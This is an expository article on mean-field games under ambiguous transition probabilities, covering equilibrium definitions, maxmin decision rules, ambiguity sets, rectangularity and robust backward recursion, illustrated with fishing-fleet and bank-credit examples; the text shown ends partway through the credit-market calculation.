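# Mean-field games under model uncertainty: equilibria when transition probabilities are ambiguous

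## What is a mean-field game, and what does it mean not to know the transition probabilities?

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large population of similar agents. Each agent is too small to shift the population as a whole, and its decisions depend on the others only through their distribution, meaning the share of agents in each possible situation. The name comes from physics, where a mean-field approximation replaces the many separate influences on one particle by their average. Two groups developed the theory independently in the mid-2000s: the mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and the control theorists Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines. Researchers have since applied it to areas including financial markets, crowd movement and epidemics.

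### A game with N agents

The theory starts from an ordinary game with finitely many players. Suppose N boats start the morning at a near fishing ground and a far ground is empty. Each skipper either stays or tries to cross. An attempt costs 1.6 in fuel and succeeds with probability 0.8; a boat that fails drifts back to the near ground. In the afternoon, every boat earns 10 times the share of the fleet at the *other* ground, so boats at the emptier ground earn more.

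The ground where a boat lies is its state, staying or crossing is its action, and a policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action based on the state. The transition kernel p(s′ | s, a, μ) gives the probability of the next state s′, given the current state s, the action a and the population distribution μ (the share of agents in each state). For the fleet, p(far | near, cross, μ) = 0.8 whatever μ is. In a model of traffic or contagion, the kernel would also depend on μ. The reward r(s, a, s′, μ) is what an agent collects in one step. For a boat, the morning's fuel counts against the reward and the afternoon's catch adds to it.

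Write Jᵢ(π¹, …, πᴺ) for the expected total reward of agent i when agent 1 follows policy π¹, agent 2 follows π², and so on. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing policy alone:

Jᵢ(π¹, …, πⁱ, …, πᴺ) ≥ Jᵢ(π¹, …, π′, …, πᴺ) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′,

where π′ takes the place of πⁱ and everyone else carries on as before. An ε-Nash equilibrium relaxes this by a small amount ε: the left side plus ε must be at least as large as the right. Somebody may still gain by deviating, but never more than ε.

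Finding such policies quickly becomes infeasible as the number of agents grows. Fifty boats on two grounds have 2⁵⁰ possible arrangements, about a million billion, and the best policy for one skipper depends on how the other forty-nine will move among them. Because the boats are interchangeable, only the number on each ground matters, which leaves 51 possibilities. But a hundred interchangeable agents can still be distributed over ten states in about 4.3 trillion ways. Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* that the number of deterministic strategy combinations grows exponentially with the number of players, and that the known algorithms that exploit interchangeability to approximate an equilibrium are typically too slow for real use.

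Limited information adds to the difficulty posed by the size of the problem, as Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016) note in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*. Agents in their game see their own state and the population distribution, but not which agent is in which state, and there was no general theory of when a Nash equilibrium exists in such games. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky therefore settled for a weaker solution, an ε-Nash equilibrium among policies that depend only on the agent's own state and the time.

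### The limit of a very large population

As the fleet grows, the share of boats that reach the far ground becomes more predictable. If every skipper tries to cross with probability ½, each boat reaches the far ground with probability 0.4. The share of the fleet that ends up there has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points with a hundred boats and about half a point with ten thousand. In the larger fleet, one skipper's choice moves the share by at most a ten-thousandth. In the limit, the population path μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, … is certain, and no single agent can alter it.

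This collapses the game into a decision problem for one representative agent, with a side condition on the path. (Saldi and his co-authors remark that mean-field games are for this reason not games in the strict sense.) For a given path μ over T steps, the agent who follows policy π expects

J(μ, π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, μₜ) ], t = 0, …, T − 1,

where s₀ has distribution μ₀, each action aₜ has distribution πₜ(· | sₜ), and each next state sₜ₊₁ has distribution p(· | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ). A standard mean-field equilibrium is a policy π\* together with a path μ\* that starts from the given μ₀ and meets two conditions:

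- Optimality: J(μ\*, π\*) ≥ J(μ\*, π) for every policy π.
- Consistency: μ\*ₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μ\*ₜ(s) π\*ₜ(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, μ\*ₜ) for every date t and state s′.

*Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games under Model Uncertainty* (Langner, Neufeld and Park, 2024) starts from this version, which uses rewards rather than costs. In the first condition, the path μ\* stays fixed while the agent compares policies. The second condition then requires that the population follow μ\* if everyone uses π\*.

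Let x be the share of boats at the far ground in the afternoon. A boat there earns 10(1 − x), and a boat at the near ground earns 10x. A skipper who stays therefore earns 10x, while one who tries to cross expects 0.8 · 10(1 − x) + 0.2 · 10x − 1.6, which is 6.4 − 16x more than staying. If everyone stayed, x would be 0 and a lone skipper could expect to gain 6.4 by trying to cross, so this is not an equilibrium. If everyone tried, x would be 0.8 and a skipper would expect to earn 6.4 less than by staying, so this is not an equilibrium either. The two actions have equal expected earnings only at x = 0.4. Consistency then determines the policy. If each skipper tries with probability q, a share 0.8q of the fleet gets across, so 0.8q = 0.4 and q = ½. In equilibrium, half the skippers try to cross, 60% of the boats end up at the near ground and 40% at the far ground, and every skipper expects to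 earn 4.

With a finite number of boats, the mean-field policy is only approximately an equilibrium. Each of N boats slightly worsens the crowding wherever it goes, and the added crowding does a little more harm at the far ground. If everyone else tosses the coin, a skipper who simply stays gains 0.8/N over one who tosses it too. For a hundred boats that is 0.008, on an income of about 4, so the mean-field policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the hundred-boat game with ε = 0.008. Saldi and colleagues proved, under continuity conditions, that in a much wider class of games the mean-field policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium for any positive ε once N is large enough.

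Lasry and Lions and the Huang group worked in continuous time, with differential equations. The discrete-time theory with finitely many states goes back to *Discrete mean field games* (Gomes, Mohr and Souza, 2009), in which agents choose their transition probabilities directly and incur a cost that depends on the choice. Two coupled equations describe the solution. One is solved backward from the last date for the value of being in each state, and the other forward from the first date for the distribution of agents. The backward equation depends on the distribution at every date and the forward equation depends on the values, so they must be solved together. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky extended the discrete-time theory to general state spaces and an infinite horizon with discounting, and let the population distribution affect both the costs and the transitions.

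One result in the paper explains why the standard theory can use such simple policies. Given the population's path, an agent who conditions only on the date and their own state does as well as one who remembers the entire history, because an agent who already knows where the population will be gains nothing by watching it.

### Risk and ambiguity

All of this assumes that the skippers face chance but know the odds, here 0.8. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight called this situation risk and distinguished it from uncertainty, which cannot be measured with numerical probabilities. Uncertainty of this kind is now called ambiguity.

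Scholars long disagreed about whether the distinction matters in practice. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose bets satisfy certain plausible axioms behaves as if they assigned a probability to every event, so for a rational person all uncertainty would reduce to risk. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) challenged this view by proposing an experiment with two urns of a hundred balls each. One holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black in an unknown proportion. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but most prefer the known urn to the unknown one, both when betting on red and when betting on black. No probability fits both preferences, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a chance below one half, although the two chances must sum to one. Ellsberg's evidence was informal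 (he had gathered the responses "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions"), but he cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman with much the same outcome. A small minority preferred the unknown urn, and some people were indifferent throughout.

### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this behaviour a precise form. A person who knows too little to settle on one probability distribution keeps a whole set C of them, evaluates each option by its lowest expected utility over the set, and takes the option whose lowest value is highest:

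choose f over g when min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] is greater than min over P in C of E_P[u(g)],

where u is the utility of an outcome and E_P is the expectation under P.

Suppose a person thinks that the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, and that utility equals dollars. The person can choose a bet that pays $100 if a ball from the known urn is red, or one that pays $110 if a ball from the unknown urn is red. An expected-utility maximiser who sees no reason to favour either colour values the bets at 50 and 55 and takes the second. Under the maxmin rule, the second bet is worth 0.4 × 110 = 44, so the person takes the first.

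The rule describes Ellsberg's majority, but Gilboa and Schmeidler also derived it from axioms. Most of the axioms are standard, such as that preferences are complete and transitive, but those about mixtures are different. Suppose you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back in the unknown urn. You win with probability ½ whatever the urn contains, since any shortage of red is a surplus of black. Somebody who dislikes ambiguity will prefer this hedge to a bet on either colour. But under the independence axiom of standard theory, a mixture of two equally good bets cannot be better than the bets themselves. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept independence only for mixtures with a sure thing, and added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They proved that preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when the maxmin rule represents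 them with some utility function and some closed, convex set of probability distributions. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent among all options.

They also offered a second interpretation, closer to what happens in mean-field games. C can be the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, rather than a description of someone's beliefs. The rule is then the same as the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald had recommended for cases where no prior distribution is available.

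The main objection to the maxmin rule is that it is far too cautious. If the unknown urn could hold anything from 0 to 100 red balls, every bet on a single colour has a worst case of zero, so a maxmin agent would give up a free $100 bet on red for one cent. *Knightian uncertainty*, an internet forum essay that rejects the rule, illustrates this with a character who remains certain, whatever the evidence, that "Nature never cuts any slack". The essay argues that ordinary expected-utility maximisers also become careful when nature behaves like an opponent, but they don't have to assume this in advance, or single out one arbitrary part of their uncertainty to assume it about.

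Defenders of the rule usually answer that the caution comes from the set of distributions, which need not contain everything conceivable. Gajdos and colleagues (2004) formalized this by separating the distributions that the available information allows from those on which a person acts. The second set is a subset of the first, and only an extremely pessimistic person keeps the whole. Someone who has drawn a few dozen balls from the unknown urn can discard the extreme compositions, which removes the one-cent absurdity. This seems to answer the objection that evidence can make no difference. But the rule still gives a barely credible distribution at the edge of the set the same standing as the best estimate in the middle, so the choice of boundary matters a great deal, and the axioms do not determine it.

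### The same unknown law for everyone

In a mean-field game, the ambiguity concerns the transition kernel. Somebody has to estimate it from data, and Langner and colleagues observe that even a good estimate has a margin of error, so the computed equilibrium may not match how a large population behaves. Suppose the skippers have a log of 40 attempted crossings, of which 26 succeeded. Their best single estimate, the nominal kernel, puts the chance of success at 0.65, with a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.80. That interval can serve as the ambiguity set, the set of transition probabilities that the agents consider possible, though sets of other shapes are also common. A maxmin skipper then picks the policy that does best when an imagined opponent, called nature, chooses the least favourable member of the set.

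Uncertainty about the transition probabilities has a further effect in a population that it doesn't have for a single decision maker, because the same wind determines every boat's chance of getting across. If half the fleet tries, the share of the fleet that arrives is 0.40 when the chance of success is 0.80, and 0.25 when it is 0.50. A larger fleet does not narrow this gap of fifteen percentage points. With ten thousand boats, individual luck averages out to within half a percentage point, but an error about the chance of success does not average out, because it is the same for every boat.

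It also changes what a cautious skipper should do. Suppose the others toss their coins as before, and our skipper assumes that 40% of the fleet will be at the far ground whatever the wind. Staying then earns 4 for certain, while trying to cross earns 0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · 4 − 1.6 = 3.4 in the worst case, when the chance of success is 0.50, so the skipper stays. But a wind that poor would hold the others back as well. Only a quarter of the fleet would reach the far ground, three quarters would crowd the near ground, and a boat that stayed would earn 2.5. A skipper who accounts for this sees that trying to cross still earns 3.4 at worst (0.5 · 7.5 + 0.5 · 2.5 − 1.6) while staying may earn only 2.5, and so tries to cross, even though the maxmin rule and the ambiguity set are unchanged.

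Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*, write that the first obstacle to a robust theory is that fixing everyone's policy and the starting distribution no longer determines the population path. An agent can therefore no longer count on acting well without observing the population, since the best action may now depend on which states the others have actually reached.

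## How is the ambiguity described, and how does an agent find its worst case?

The problem is simplest for an agent who takes the population's path as given, like the skipper who assumed that 40% of the fleet would be at the far ground whatever the wind. The others affect this agent only through rewards and ambiguity sets, which the agent can work out in advance because it knows μₜ at every date. The agent therefore faces a robust Markov decision process, in which one decision maker moves among states while nature picks the transition probabilities from a set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces such models back to 1973 and dates their active study from the mid-2000s, when Garud Iyengar, and Arnab Nilim with Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve them backward from the last date. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem later extended the method to a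 wider class of sets.

### Kinds of ambiguity set

Langner and colleagues describe the ambiguity with a map that assigns each combination of date, state, action and population distribution a set 𝒫ₜ(s, a, μ) of possible distributions of the next state. In one of their examples, the agents are financial institutions, and the state records whether an institution's loans are performing. The probability that its next loans perform lies in an interval of fixed width. Spending on risk management and a larger share of performing portfolios in the population both move the interval up. Given the population's path, an institution knows the interval but not where the true probability lies within it.

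With more than two states there are several ways to draw such a set. Write p̂ for the nominal distribution of the next state, given some state and action. Four kinds of set are common:

- Probability intervals: every p with l(s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s′) for each next state s′, where l and u are fixed bounds.
- A total-variation ball: every p with ½ Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ ρ. The left side is the amount of probability that has to move to turn p̂ into p, so nature may move up to ρ from any states to any others.
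- A Wasserstein-1 ball: every p that nature can reach from p̂ at a transport cost of at most ρ, where moving a mass m over a distance d costs m · d. This requires a distance between states.
- A relative-entropy ball: every p with Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) ≤ ρ. Nature may reweight the outcomes that p̂ allows, but cannot give any probability to an outcome that p̂ rules out, because the sum would be infinite.

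The choice should reflect the kind of error the modeller fears. Langner and colleagues use a Wasserstein ball for a crowd on a line of five positions, where people may end up somewhere other than they intended. Being pushed one position too far is a smaller error than ending up at the opposite end, and only the Wasserstein ball accounts for this difference. If the states have no natural distance between them, as with "healthy" and "infected", total variation or relative entropy makes more sense. Relative entropy is a poor choice when data are scarce, because an event not yet observed gets a nominal probability of zero and then stays impossible.

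The fleet has only two states, one unit apart, so nature can only move probability from one to the other. Total-variation and Wasserstein balls are then both intervals. The shape of the set matters only when there are three or more states.

### One minimisation, worked

Suppose the next state is one of three positions on a line, 0, 1 and 2. These positions are worth 10, 6 and 0, and their nominal probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the nominal expected value is 0.5 · 10 + 0.3 · 6 = 6.8. The worst case is the lowest expected value over all distributions within a radius of 0.1 of the nominal one.

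Total variation distance depends only on how much probability moves, regardless of where it goes, so nature moves it where the value drops most. Here it moves 0.1 from position 0 to position 2, which lowers the expected value by 10 per unit of probability moved. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 5.8.

Under Wasserstein-1, nature moves probability where the value drops most per unit of distance. Moving from position 0 to position 2 loses 10 over a distance of 2, or 5 per unit, while moving from position 1 to position 2 loses 6 over a distance of 1. Nature therefore moves 0.1 of probability from position 1 to position 2, which gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and an expected value of 6.2. With a radius above 0.3, it would move all the probability at position 1 and then start moving probability from position 0 to position 2.

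Relative entropy distorts the probabilities more smoothly. The worst distribution is proportional to p̂(s′) exp(−v(s′)/θ), where v(s′) is the value of the next state and θ is set so that the constraint holds exactly. With a radius of 0.1, θ is about 9.25, the probabilities are roughly 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38, and the expected value is about 5.0. A radius of 0.1 means something different for each kind of ball, so this result does not make relative entropy the more cautious measure.

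These differences can change which action the agent chooses. If a second action leads to position 1 for certain, it is worth 6. The risky action is worth 6.8 under the nominal probabilities and 6.2 in the worst case over the Wasserstein ball, so an agent using either value chooses the risky action. In the worst case over the total-variation ball it is worth only 5.8, so the agent chooses the safe action.

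### Choosing the radius

In applications, the set is usually a ball around an estimate, meant to be large enough to contain the true kernel with high probability. Grand-Clément gives the reason as an exercise. If the true kernel lies in the set, the robust policy earns at least its worst-case value, because that value is the minimum over the set. So the probability that the policy earns at least this value is no smaller than the probability that the set contains the true kernel.

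For total variation, a few lines turn this into a radius. The total-variation distance between p̂ and p equals the largest difference between p̂(B) and p(B) over all sets B of next states. If p̂ comes from n independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality says that p̂(B) exceeds p(B) by more than ρ with probability at most exp(−2nρ²). With S states there are 2^S − 2 sets to check, leaving out the empty set and the set of all states, so

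P(distance > ρ) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−2nρ²).

Setting the right side to 5% gives ρ = √( ln(20 · (2^S − 2)) / (2n) ). With three states, a radius of 0.1 takes about 240 observations of the same action in the same state. Covering six state-action pairs at once, with a sixth of the 5% allotted to each, takes about 330 observations per pair. The radius is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data.

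For the skippers' log of 40 crossings, the formula gives 0.65 ± 0.21, compared with ± 0.15 from the usual normal approximation. The interval is wider because the bound holds for any sample size. The agent also doesn't need the set to contain the true kernel, since a policy can achieve its guaranteed value even when the kernel lies outside it, so a radius chosen this way tends to be too large. The guarantee also holds only if the agent is right about the population's path, which is a strong assumption if the same unknown kernel moves everyone else. Langner and colleagues instead compute numerical examples for five radii from 0 to 1, which shows how sensitive the outcome is to the radius but not which radius is appropriate.

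### Rectangular sets and the backward recursion

So far nature has picked a distribution for only one state and action. A kernel for the whole problem is a table with a row of probabilities for every date, state and action. An ambiguity set is rectangular if nature can choose each row without regard to the others, so that any combination of admissible rows is an admissible table. The name comes from geometry, because in a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the allowed values of y do not depend on x.

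Langner and colleagues make this assumption, and so does Wang (2026) in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches*. Specialists call it sa-rectangularity, for "state-action". Under the weaker s-rectangularity, nature still chooses separately for each state, but its choices of rows for different actions in that state may be constrained jointly.

Rectangularity breaks the agent's problem into small pieces. At the last decision date, T − 1, an agent in state s who takes action a has one reward left to collect, and only one row of the table affects it. Nature can pick the worst row without giving up anything elsewhere. The action is therefore worth the minimum expected reward over that row's set, and the agent takes the action with the highest minimum. One date earlier, each possible next state carries a value that this calculation has already settled, and the same argument applies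 to the reward plus that value. With V_T = 0, the recursion for t = T − 1, …, 0 is

Qₜ(s, a) = min over p in 𝒫ₜ(s, a, μₜ) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′, μₜ) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

Vₜ(s) = max over a of Qₜ(s, a).

The three-position calculation was one such minimisation, and the comparison with the safe action was the maximisation that follows. Randomising over actions cannot improve on the best single action, because an average of the values Qₜ(s, a) never exceeds the largest. Solving the whole problem takes one minimisation for each date, state and action.

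Wang's game has no last date. Its rewards continue for ever, with a discount factor γ below one, and its population distribution stays constant. A single equation then replaces the recursion:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a, μ) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′, μ) + γV(s′) ].

If two guesses for V differ by at most c, the right-hand sides differ by at most γc. Repeated substitution from any starting guess therefore converges to the only solution.

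### Why the policy and the worst-case kernel form a saddle point

The recursion yields two things: a policy π\* that picks a maximising action in every state at every date, and a kernel p\* made up of the minimising rows. Let G(π, p) be the expected total reward along the given path when the agent follows π and the kernel is p. Langner and colleagues prove that

G(π, p\*) ≤ G(π\*, p\*) ≤ G(π\*, p)

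for every policy π and every admissible kernel p. Neither the agent nor nature can gain by changing its choice alone, which is what makes the pair a saddle point.

For the right-hand inequality, let the agent follow π\* and let nature use any admissible p. At date T − 1, action a has an expected reward of at least Q_{T−1}(s, a), which is the minimum over the admissible rows. The policy uses only actions for which Q_{T−1}(s, a) = V_{T−1}(s), so its expected reward is at least V_{T−1}(s). Replacing the last reward by V_{T−1}(s) therefore cannot raise the expected total. By the same argument, replacing the reward at date T − 2 plus V_{T−1} by V_{T−2} cannot raise it either, and repeating this back to date 0 shows that G(π\*, p) is at least Σ μ₀(s)V₀(s).

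For the left-hand inequality, suppose nature uses p\* and the agent follows any policy π. The expected reward plus next value from action a then equals Qₜ(s, a), and its average over the actions that π takes is at most Vₜ(s). Working back to date 0 in the same way shows that G(π, p\*) is at most Σ μ₀(s)V₀(s). When the agent uses π\* and nature uses p\*, both bounds apply, so G(π\*, p\*) equals that sum.

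Only the left-hand inequality needs rectangularity. The right-hand one holds for any set of tables whose rows come from the sets 𝒫ₜ(s, a, μₜ). The left-hand one relies on p\*, which combines the worst rows for all dates, states and actions in one table, and without rectangularity that table may not be in the ambiguity set. The recursion then still gives a lower bound on what π\* earns, but there may be no table in the ambiguity set that attains it.

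A saddle point means that the order of moves doesn't matter, so the agent would do no better by seeing nature's table before choosing a policy. Such results usually rely on convex sets. Grand-Clément shows that sa-rectangular sets don't need to be convex, because nature can minimise row by row without adapting to the policy. Langner and colleagues do assume convexity, but they need it to prove that an equilibrium exists.

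The kernel p\* is worst for π\*, but another policy may have a different worst case. A policy that does best against p\* is also not necessarily robust. Suppose p\* never leads to some state, and a policy copies π\* everywhere except in that state, where it chooses a bad action. This policy earns as much as π\* against p\*, but it could earn less under another kernel that does lead to that state.

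### Can nature be inconsistent?

Rectangularity allows combinations of rows that no single state of the world would produce. Suppose a wind that helps boats on the way out hinders them on the way back, so that a trip out succeeds with probability w and a trip back with probability 1.3 − w, for some w between 0.5 and 0.8. The round trip then succeeds with probability w(1.3 − w), which is at least 0.40. A rectangular set also allows a probability of 0.5 for each leg, as if the boat met a headwind in both directions, and this lowers the probability of completing the round trip to 0.25. If a completed trip pays 10 and setting out costs 3, the trip is worth 1 in the worst single wind and −0.5 in the rectangular worst case, so a skipper who uses the rectangular set stays in port.

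This inconsistency can arise between states, actions and dates, but not between agents. In the finite games of Langner and colleagues, agents who take the same action in the same state at the same date face the same transition probabilities. All boats on their way out have the same wind, but boats on their way back may have a different one.

Such links between rows are common in practice. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points to shared parameters that affect the transition probabilities in many states. Even when each row is estimated from its own data, a rectangular set built from separate intervals includes the case where every estimate is wrong in the least favourable direction at the same time.

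Rectangularity also removes the benefit of learning, as an example from Grand-Clément illustrates. An agent repeatedly chooses between two roads, one leading to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and then returns to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent who knows the good road earns 4.74. An agent who does not know it, but knows that the roads never change, can pick at random once and use the good road from then on, for an expected 4.29. If nature can swap the roads before each choice, experience does not help, and the agent can do no better than choose at random every time, for an expected 2.37. Under sa-rectangularity, nature can make both roads bad, so the guaranteed reward is zero.

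One reply is that the alternative is often intractable, because without any restriction on the set, even computing the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses a traveller who has no choices to make and earns 1 on each visit to the home town. Nature picks the probability of taking each road, with the constraint that the probabilities of entering any town also sum to one. The worst case is the longest possible absence from home, which is a tour that visits every other town once before returning. Computing the worst case therefore also determines whether a road map has such a tour, a problem known to be NP-hard.

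There is little hope of keeping the backward recursion while relaxing the rectangularity assumption. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets are the only ones for which the recursion works whatever the rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) develops the best-known alternative, which builds every row as a mixture of a few shared factors and lets nature choose each factor separately. The recursion then works if rewards do not depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the worst-case values are then the same as for a rectangular set, so the extra structure does not make the agent any less cautious. The games of Langner and colleagues and of Wang also need not meet this condition, since their rewards may depend on the next state.

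Time consistency is another argument for rectangular sets. Suppose a skipper who reaches the far ground can also sell the catch there for 5.5 instead of sailing back. With a single wind for both legs, the plan to go and return is worth 1 in the worst case, as before, and the plan to go and sell there is worth 0.5 · 5.5 − 3 = −0.25. The skipper sets out, meaning to return. But arrival rules out none of the possible winds, and from the far ground the return trip is worth 0.5 · 10 = 5 in the worst case, less than the 5.5 on offer. The skipper therefore sells, which completes a plan that looked worse than staying in port. A rectangular set prevents such reversals because the agent uses the same values for the first decision and the later ones. Liang and colleagues suspect that the equilibrium of Langner and colleagues is time-inconsistent, but their complaint is about precommitment. For a fixed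 path, the agent has no reason to change plans under the recursion.

How much the objection matters depends on whether the unknown can change between decisions. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a static nature, whose table is the same at every date and after every history, from one that responds to the history, including the agent's latest action. Grand-Clément proves that if nature can choose again at each date after seeing the state and action, the agent faces the same problem as under the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the original one. So 0.25 is the correct worst case if the wind can turn while the boat is at the far ground. But a rectangular set overstates the danger when the unknown is a constant, such as how contagious a disease is.

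There has been some progress on constants of that kind. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies sets that limit the total deviation from the nominal kernel over the whole table, so a large error in one row leaves less room for errors elsewhere. Each way of dividing the total among the rows gives an sa-rectangular set, and the full set is the union of these infinitely many sets. The paper uses this structure to compute the worst case of a given policy, and reports that its method far outperforms brute-force search.

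In their mean-field game, Liang and colleagues relax rectangularity in a milder way. They start from a separate set for each state and action, but also require the Wasserstein distance between any two rows to be at most L times the distance between their state-action pairs. Nature can still choose afresh at each date, but it cannot make one action safe and an almost identical one disastrous. When the sets are Wasserstein balls, they suggest setting L to the rate at which the nominal kernel's rows change.

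## What is an equilibrium when agents take the population's path as given?

In an equilibrium, the population path that agents take as given is the path their actions produce. The backward recursion does not ensure this, because it computes how an agent should act along any given path, including ones that no population would follow. For example, the cautious skipper who expected 40% of the fleet at the far ground stayed at the near one. If every skipper reasons this way, nobody crosses, and the expected 40% is wrong.

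To find such a path for the fleet, let x again be the share of boats at the far ground in the afternoon. When x is below one half, the worst case for a crossing is the lowest chance of success, 0.50, so trying to cross is worth 0.5 · (10 − 20x) − 1.6 = 3.4 − 10x more than staying. The two actions are equally good only at x = 0.34. At any other x, all skippers would make the same choice, and that choice would not produce x.

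This determines how many boats arrive, but not how many skippers try. If the chance of success is 0.80, 42.5% of them have to try, and if it is 0.50, 68% do. The skippers know only that the chance lies somewhere between these values, so the theory needs a rule for which value to apply to the fleet's crossings. Langner and colleagues use the worst case the skippers fear, 0.50, so 68% try to cross in their equilibrium.

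### The definition

Langner and colleagues posted their definition in October 2024 and revised the paper in November 2026. Their equilibrium consists of a population path μ\*, a policy π\* and a kernel p\*. Write G(μ, π, p) for the expected total reward of an agent who follows π along the path μ while nature uses p. The path starts from the given distribution μ₀, and the triple meets three conditions:

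- Robust optimality: min over p of G(μ\*, π\*, p) ≥ min over p of G(μ\*, π, p) for every policy π.
- Worst case: p\* minimises G(μ\*, π\*, p) over all admissible kernels p, and π\* maximises G(μ\*, π, p\*) over all policies π.
- Consistency: μ\*ₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μ\*ₜ(s) π\*ₜ(a | s) p\*ₜ(s′ | s, a, μ\*ₜ) for every date t and state s′.

We can call this the fixed-path definition, because the population's path stays fixed while nature minimises. If the ambiguity set contains a single kernel, nature has nothing to choose and the conditions reduce to those of a standard mean-field equilibrium.

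Together, the conditions on π\* and p\* make the pair a saddle point along μ\*, like the pair that the recursion yields. π\* must be the best policy against p\* as well as robustly optimal, because robust optimality alone can allow equilibria in which agents make avoidable mistakes. Suppose nature can send an agent to either of two ports. At port B the agent earns nothing. At port C it can earn 1, or make a mistake and earn nothing. Nature can always choose B, so no policy guarantees more than 0, and a policy that makes the mistake at C is still robustly optimal. Sending everyone to C is one of the worst cases against that policy. Without the extra requirement, there would be an equilibrium in which the whole population is at C and earns nothing. The requirement rules this out, because an agent who knew that nature would choose C would not make the mistake.

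### The order of choice

The definition is easiest to understand as a procedure. It starts with a proposed population path, which stays fixed while the agent solves its problem, as in the standard theory of Saldi and colleagues. The agent compares policies by the reward each gives under its worst-case kernel in the ambiguity set, and chooses the best one. The consistency condition then requires that the chosen policy and its worst-case kernel, applied to the whole population, reproduce the proposed path. If they don't, the path is not an equilibrium path.

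During the search, the path and the kernel need not be consistent. When our skipper considers a 0.80 chance of success, the share of other boats at the far ground stays at 34%, even though 68% of the fleet tries to cross and a 0.80 chance would bring 54% across. Langner and colleagues state explicitly that they do not, at that stage, require the path to match what the policies and kernels under comparison would generate.

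When an agent takes the population's path as fixed, the backward recursion still solves the agent's problem, and the resulting policy depends only on the date and the agent's own state. Liang and colleagues call such an equilibrium open-loop and consider this a weakness, because the policy cannot adapt if the population leaves its expected path.

### A credit market

Langner and colleagues work out an equilibrium by hand for their example of financial institutions, here called banks. Each bank holds a portfolio of short-lived loans and replaces most of it before the next date. The state s is 1 if the current portfolio is performing (borrowers generally repay) and 0 if it is impaired. The action a is 1 if the bank pays for extra risk management, such as hedging or monitoring borrowers more closely, and 0 otherwise.

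Let m be the share of banks whose portfolios are performing. The next state is a Bernoulli variable, a coin toss with a probability θ of showing 1. The bank knows only that this probability lies in an interval:

c + δa + βm ≤ θ ≤ c + δa + βm + h.

The reward is

r(s, a, s′, m) = Ms + s′ + λm − κa.

The current state does not affect θ, because the new portfolio consists mostly of new loans. A performing portfolio pays 1 when the bank renews its loans and M at the next date, when the new portfolio has become the current one. The paper leaves the coefficients general, and the values below are one possible choice.

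| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Lowest chance of a performing portfolio with no extra risk management and no other performing portfolios in the market | 0.1 |
| δ | Increase in the chance from extra risk management | 0.05 |
| β | Increase in the chance if all portfolios in the market perform rather than none | 0.3 |
| h | Width of the interval | 0.2 |
| M | Reward for a current portfolio that performs | 1 |
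| λ | Direct reward from a healthy market | 0 |
| κ | Cost of extra risk management | 0.02 |

Let there be two decision dates, so T = 2, and let half the portfolios perform at the start. The paper requires at least two dates, positive values for M, β, δ and h, and values of at least zero for the rest. It adds three inequalities:

- c + β + δ + h ≤ 1, so that θ never exceeds one. Here the sum is 0.65.
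- κ ≤ δ, so that extra risk management is worth its cost even at the last date. Here 0.02 ≤ 0.05.
- M > κ + δ(1 + (T − 1)(M + 1 + λ + κ)). Here the right side is 0.02 + 0.05 · 3.02 = 0.171, well below 1. This condition matters only when the number of banks is finite.

To find the equilibrium, we first guess that every bank always pays for extra risk management and that θ is always at the bottom of its interval. The share of performing portfolios then falls from m₀ = 0.5 to m₁ = 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.3. We hold this path fixed and work backward.

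At date 1, θ lies between 0.19 and 0.39 without extra risk management and between 0.24 and 0.44 with it. The only part of the reward still open is s′, which pays 1 if the new portfolio performs, so nature picks the lowest θ in either case. This gives

Q₁(s, 0) = s + 0.19 and Q₁(s, 1) = s + 0.24 − 0.02 = s + 0.22.

Extra risk management is ahead by 0.03, and V₁(s) = s + 0.22.

At date 0, θ is at least 0.25 without extra risk management and at least 0.30 with it. A performing portfolio now adds 1 to the current reward and another 1 to V₁, so nature again picks the lowest θ, and

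Q₀(s, 0) = s + 2 · 0.25 + 0.22 = s + 0.72,

Q₀(s, 1) = s + 2 · 0.30 − 0.02 + 0.22 = s + 0.80.

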